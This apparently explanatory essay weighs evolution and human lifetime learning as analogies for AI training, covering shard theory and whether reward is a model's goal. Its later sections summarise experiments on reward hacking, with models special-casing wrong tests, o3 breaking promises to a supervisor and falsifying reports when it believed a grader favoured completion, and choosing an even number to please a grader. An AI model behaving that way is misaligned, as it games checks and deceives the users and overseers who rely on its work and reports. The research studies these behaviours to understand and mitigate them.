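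But breeders often get traits they didn't select for. People bred pugs for flat faces, and the dogs also have trouble breathing. Natural selection leaves some traits uncontrolled too. Tigers are orange because the deer they hunt can't easily tell orange from green, so there was no selection for a colour that would also hide them from humans. A developer who tests only some of a model's behaviour may likewise leave other traits uncontrolled without knowing it. Dogs also started out as social mammals, which limited how strange they could become, but a neural network has no such starting point.

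The essay acknowledges a larger gap, which is that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might decide to replace humans with owners who were better at loving dogs. Breeders have never had to find out how a dog would behave with power over its owner. AI developers can't safely give an AI that kind of power to see what it does, and a staged test works only if the AI believes it is real. The dog example therefore gives some reason for optimism about systems that people can still observe and retrain, more than the evolution argument would suggest. But it offers little guidance about the book's subject, systems that people can no longer correct.

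### Does selection have a goal, and do people serve it?

Another objection to the comparison is that evolution is not a person and wants nothing, as the LessWrong writer peralice points out in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026). By itself this does little to weaken the comparison, because gradient descent wants nothing either. The comparison requires only that each process tends to increase some quantity.

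It is less clear that selection increases a single quantity. Soot from English factories made dark peppered moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths became common. When the air cleared, selection favoured pale moths again. Biologists would say that it favoured fitter moths throughout, but "fitter" here only means whichever colour was becoming more common. On this view, selection gave human ancestors a mixture of particular desires, such as to have sex, gain status and look after their children, and people today still have them. People who care about other things more than children have then not abandoned an original aim, because the aim was always mixed. Training may be similar, though. Each step of gradient descent responds to the current batch of examples, and "the objective" summarises many such steps.

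Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard. He puts their score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to break the link with fitness, he would expect to find traces of other species that developed technology and then died out because they stopped reproducing. He knows of none. He accepts that people could only find themselves in a surviving lineage, but says they could still have found the ruins of others.

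Commenters replied that selection increases the *relative frequency* of gene variants, not their numbers, and one of them gave an example that fits the formula *p′ = pw / w̄*. Suppose half of a population carries a variant that gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but also reduces everyone's offspring, carriers included, by 40%. The reduction multiplies both *w* and *w̄* by 0.6, so it cancels out. The variant rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation, just as it would have without the harm, and it can keep spreading until the species is extinct. Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole groups and species. It does, but selection between variants within a population is usually much stronger, so the commenters seem right about what selection favours.

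By that standard people do rather badly. A man who donated to sperm banks at every opportunity could have hundreds of children with very little effort, and almost no one does it for that reason. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise a person's fitness, but an urge to donate sperm looks like such a change. Sperm banks are too recent for selection to have responded to them. Cannell expects that it would respond, so that if most people stopped wanting children, the descendants of those who did want them would take over. An AI developer can make a similar correction only while retraining remains possible.

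Whether people count as aligned with selection also depends on how one describes its result. Peralice argues that most people want a future with people like themselves in it, and that this is the same as wanting to propagate their genes, because selection spreads heritable traits rather than a particular molecule. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* doubts that parents care whether their children have genomes at all. *Have we really forsaken natural selection* finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" and argues that selection in the broadest sense isn't about genes, so on its view such indifference need not count as a failure. Perhaps the fairest verdict came from a commenter under peralice's post, who said that people produce far more babies than chance would predict and far fewer than they could. One could describe that outcome as either alignment or misalignment.

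Peralice accepts the weak claim but thinks evolution can't support a stronger one. Experiments on AI systems now provide direct evidence, and even poor direct evidence should outweigh a loose analogy, just as reports from a particular war are better evidence of its casualties than the average of past wars. Peralice also objects that the analogy pairs the wrong things. Selection shapes a genome, from which each brain must grow and learn its values, while training adjusts the finished network itself. Trying to fix a person's goals through the genome is more like trying to fix an AI's goals by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which no developer is attempting.

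## Lifetime learning as the rival comparison

"Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" describes how natural selection builds the reward circuitry, the genetically specified parts of the brain that issue reward signals, and how each brain then learns from those signals over a lifetime. Arguments from evolution compare AI training to natural selection, but Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes, who all work on AI alignment, think training looks much more like lifetime learning.

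Byrnes made this case in 2021. On his account, selection did a programmer's job. It produced a learning algorithm, which then ran inside each skull and acquired nearly all of the knowledge and skill. AI developers write the learning algorithm themselves. The counterpart of selection is therefore a research team improving its code, and the counterpart of a training run is one person growing up. Pope later set out the correspondence in levels:

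| Role | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Determines how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations, the numbers a network computes for its current input |

Selection acts only on the top row, and what a brain has learned dies with it unless culture passes it on.

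### Pope's reasons

In 2022, Pope gave five reasons for preferring the comparison with human learning. One was that no ancestor had the concept of fitness. The other four concerned how similar the two cases are and how much anyone can learn from them.

Training resembles a brain's learning both in what it changes and in scale. A genome has very few adjustable parts compared with a brain or a large network, and experience with neural networks suggests that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns. Lifetime learning also provides far more cases to study, since our species evolved only once but billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains, rewards and surroundings. Those people cover more of the range of possible learning processes than one evolutionary history does, although Pope admits that they still cover very little of it. Researchers can also observe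 and experiment on learning today, while nobody knows exactly which pressures acted on human ancestors.

Pope adds that a person's learning process, rewards and environment "screen off" evolution's influence on their values. In symbols,

*P(values | learning process, rewards, environment, evolution) = P(values | learning process, rewards, environment)*

If someone already knew all three things about a person, also knowing why selection built people that way would not help them predict that person's values. This seems right, but it takes the rewards as given, and the squirrel at the bird feeder went wrong because of its rewards. The billions of people are also less varied than their number suggests, because they share nearly the same reward circuitry. They resemble many runs of one design on different data.

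Pope's rough weights were 60% for human learning, 4% for evolution and 36% for everything else, including economics, game theory and results from machine learning. He called them "not very deeply considered", and later wrote that he had moved quite a lot towards the machine-learning results. That shift is sensible because children are a stand-in for neural networks, and researchers can now test the networks themselves.

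### Ice cream

Yudkowsky has used ice cream, which our ancestors never ate, as another example of the inherited taste for sugar and fat going wrong. Applied to AI, the example suggests that a system trained in one environment will keep pursuing the same goal in another, with bad results.

Pope (2023) objects that nobody trained a person on the savannah and then moved them to a city. A child born today starts learning afresh, eats ice cream, gets a large reward and comes to want more. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which is mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs". On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate learners whose different experiences led to different desires, so comparing them is a poor model of one trained system behaving differently after its release.

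The objection works for people who grew up with ice cream, but less well for whoever first made it. That person had learned to like honey and cream and extended those tastes to something new. Likewise, adults who started taking the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had formed their desires before it existed.

A bigger difficulty is that the reward circuitry itself did pass from one environment to another without changing. It evolved where sugar was scarce, so the taste for ice cream is a failure of outer rather than inner alignment. AI developers can make the same mistake, because they can test a reward function only on the behaviour of the models they have. Pope answers that developers can stop rewarding bad behaviour, whereas selection could not penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. That helps as long as the developers can recognize the bad behaviour.

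### From sugar to juice

Pope and Turner explain human desires with their own shard theory, published in 2022. The theory assumes that most of the brain's detailed wiring starts out random, that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and corrects its errors, and that reward strengthens the thinking that led to it.

In the paper's main example, the genes specify a circuit that issues a reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and takes a sip. The reward strengthens whatever led the baby to pick up the pouch, and the baby acquires a reflex to reach for a pouch in the middle of its visual field. A pouch behind the baby does not yet affect its behavior.

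Meanwhile, by predicting what comes next, the baby's brain builds a world model, an internal representation of the baby's surroundings and how things behave. Eventually this includes juice that is out of sight. One day the baby knows that there is juice behind it, happens to turn round, sees the pouch and reaches for it. The reward also strengthens turning round when the baby believes that juice is behind it. The baby's response to a shape in view has become connected to the concept of juice.

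The baby then learns to plan crudely, since choosing movements by their predicted results also leads to rewards. By now it has many learned influences on its decisions. Pope and Turner call a group of these influences a shard if similar rewards built them up. A shard is most active in situations like those where the rewards occurred. They describe shards as "bidding" for plans, which means only that each shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely.

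The juice shard favours plans that lead to drinking juice, not plans that merely activate the sugar circuit, because the thought "this will activate my sugar circuit" never helped cause the baby's reaching and so was never strengthened by reward. If the baby grows up and considers having a wire put into the reward circuitry, the adult's world model predicts constant reward but less juice, so the juice shard counts against the plan. Pope and Turner conclude that people are "value shard-executors", echoing Yudkowsky's "adaptation-executers".

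They use the same idea to explain why people will ruin expensive shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but won't give the same money to save a distant one. Most of the rewards that taught people to help children came face to face. The theory also rules out some claims, such as that tall sunflowers make people timid, because no plausible history of rewards could have produced such a shard. Still, most of their examples explain behaviour that everyone already knew about, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

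### How much the genes can specify

Shard theory depends on the claim, which Turner defended separately in 2022, that the genome cannot point to concepts a brain has yet to learn. To make people fear death directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death. But each brain forms that concept for itself, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent it. An engineer who wanted an AI to value trees would face the same problem before training, because the network has no concept of a tree yet and nobody knows where one will form.

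Sense organs are different because their connections are in predictable places, so genes could attach a simple detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the retina and have it issue a reward. Turner considers whether learned concepts might also end up in predictable places, but says that people blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain areas. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being at a fixed location would fail in blind people, yet they care about others.

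Commenters suggested ways round this. An innate circuit could respond to a crude cue at the right age, and the learned concept that matches the cue could then take over, as happens when a newly hatched duckling fixes on whatever it sees moving and treats it as its mother. Genes could also rely on the systems that regulate hunger and other bodily states, which had to work before any complex brain existed. Turner took some of these ideas seriously. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 4%, then at 8% after talking to Ngo, and later at 3%. Given the duckling example, these figures seem too low, at least if a crude cue that usually picks out the right concept counts as access.

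Much of this agrees with Yudkowsky's 2007 post, where genes also attach reward to something a sensor can detect and leave the rest to learning. The two accounts differ on how many human desires selection built individually. Yudkowsky draws on evolutionary psychology, and in "Thou Art Godshatter" he presents human values as a large collection of separate drives. Pope and Turner think that a few crude rewards and a general learning process can explain most of that variety.

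The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in 2022 that many values are heritable, including political and religious ones, and that heritability tends to increase with age. If experience mattered most, one might expect the reverse. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences. A simple estimate compares identical twins with fraternal twins, who share half as much of the genetic variation:

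*h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)*

If identical twins' political views correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability is 40%. But this number doesn't show how the genes have their effect. They might make approval more rewarding, or make someone anxious and so lead them into different experiences. Turner made a similar point to a commenter, replying that mathematical ability also appears to be heritable although our ancestors were never selected for it. And if genes wired the same fear into everyone, its heritability would be zero. Miller's evidence therefore counts against the view that genes hardly matter, but that isn't quite shard theory's view.

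Romantic jealousy looks like a harder case for shard theory. When a commenter asked how it could grow out of simple rewards, a proponent replied "I don't know", then guessed that imitation and bad experiences of ending up alone might explain it. Jealousy is common and intense, and there are obvious reasons why selection would have favoured it. Until shard theory's proponents can explain it better, Yudkowsky's larger set of innate drives seems more plausible here.

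### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

If babies come to want juice rather than reward, the same might be true of AI systems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) claims that deep reinforcement learning agents, meaning neural networks that learn from reward, "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can have only one, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. In 2023 he added that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely the network is to take each action and don't plan with a learned model of the environment.

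The simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the parameters *θ* after each action by

*θ ← θ + αR ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s)*

where *π_θ(a | s)* is the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward that followed, and *α* sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of picking up a piece of trash, and its only parameter is the log-odds of doing so. If it picks up the trash, *R* is 1 and *α* is 1, the chance rises to about 21%. If *R* is 0, the chance stays at 10%. The reward controls how much the network changes, but it is not something the network has to represent or want.

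An obvious reply is that training selects for networks that get high reward, so it should produce networks that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for fitness and did not produce creatures that aim at fitness. One counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, though it may look odd for Pope's collaborator to rely on evolution. Turner adds that if a robot gets reward only when it puts trash away, selecting for reward equally selects for putting trash away.

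Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent. He guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That fits badly with the simple version of the juice story, although he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal.

Pope accepts that people fail to maximize their reward. Most would refuse to press a button that flooded their reward circuitry but killed someone they love. So lifetime learning also produces goals that differ from what it reinforces, and anyone who defines inner alignment as a match between the two has to count people as inner alignment failures. Pope finds this fairly reassuring because the goals stay close to past rewards. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs wouldn't use great power to get rid of them.

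In "Contra Shard Theory" (2022), Nate Soares responded to Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds, and doubted that the goals would stay close enough. He expected the AI to acquire a jumble of desires for things that had accompanied diamonds in training, and thought that a powerful AI might satisfy them best by filling the universe with something that isn't diamond. The dog example doesn't answer this objection. People who loved dogs bred the pug, and an AI's idea of a diamond could presumably differ from ours much more than their idea of a dog differed from everyone else's.

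### Good answers for bad reasons

If reward strengthens the thinking behind an action, rewarding only good actions may not be enough. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this on reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the developer did not intend. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to add a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

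The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked the results with another model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then removed the instruction from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini on them.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before, although every answer it had trained on was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased. The reasoning before the answers probably caused the increase. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that one was wrong. Training on the same examples without the instruction also increased hacking in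 GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, but by less than training with the instruction did.

Turner considers this a success for the view that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. The experiment suggests that the reasons for an action matter as well as its results. However, the model learned by imitating filtered examples that included the reasoning, so it had direct practice in thinking about tests. Commenters pointed out that training on the answers alone would show whether the reasoning was responsible. Azarbal and colleagues say that this effect is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

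The effect can also work in the other direction. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026) describes generating answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training on them as if the instructions had permitted it. This made models less likely to learn to flatter, write special-case code to pass incorrect tests, or overwrite the function that evaluates them.

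### Do models pursue reward itself?

When language models began to cheat on coding tests, some readers concluded that Turner was wrong. He replied that he had never denied that models would find unintended ways to complete a task. His claim was about models that pursue the reward signal itself, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. He cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards doing this, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

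But Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent would learn to value other things before it knew what reward was, as children value their friends before they hear about reward circuitry. Language models, however, read about reward and about AI systems that pursue it before their reinforcement learning starts, so reward can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. The missing-concept objection therefore applies to the comparison with children, because babies lack the concept of reward that language models have. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one on its own.

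The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception. The researchers changed what models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their work, and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognize that it was being tested.

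Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
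|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. So did harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, leaders or an invented European law grew during training, while its preferences among the other three changed much less. The late version was therefore probably not just better at absorbing the documents.

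Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. They compared how often each model used a certain coding style when the grader favoured it and when the grader opposed it. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before the hacking training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

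None of this quite meets Turner's definition. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its task has still finished the task, and it hasn't interfered with the reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an example that comes closer, though the researchers picked it by hand. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

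The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. A model might treat OpenAI's grader as better evidence of what OpenAI wants than its leaders' statements, though that wouldn't explain why the model also favored the grader over users. The growth during training was observed in only one run. Even so, the late o3 was honest mainly when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, which makes it less like the juice-loving child than Turner's 2022 essay would suggest.
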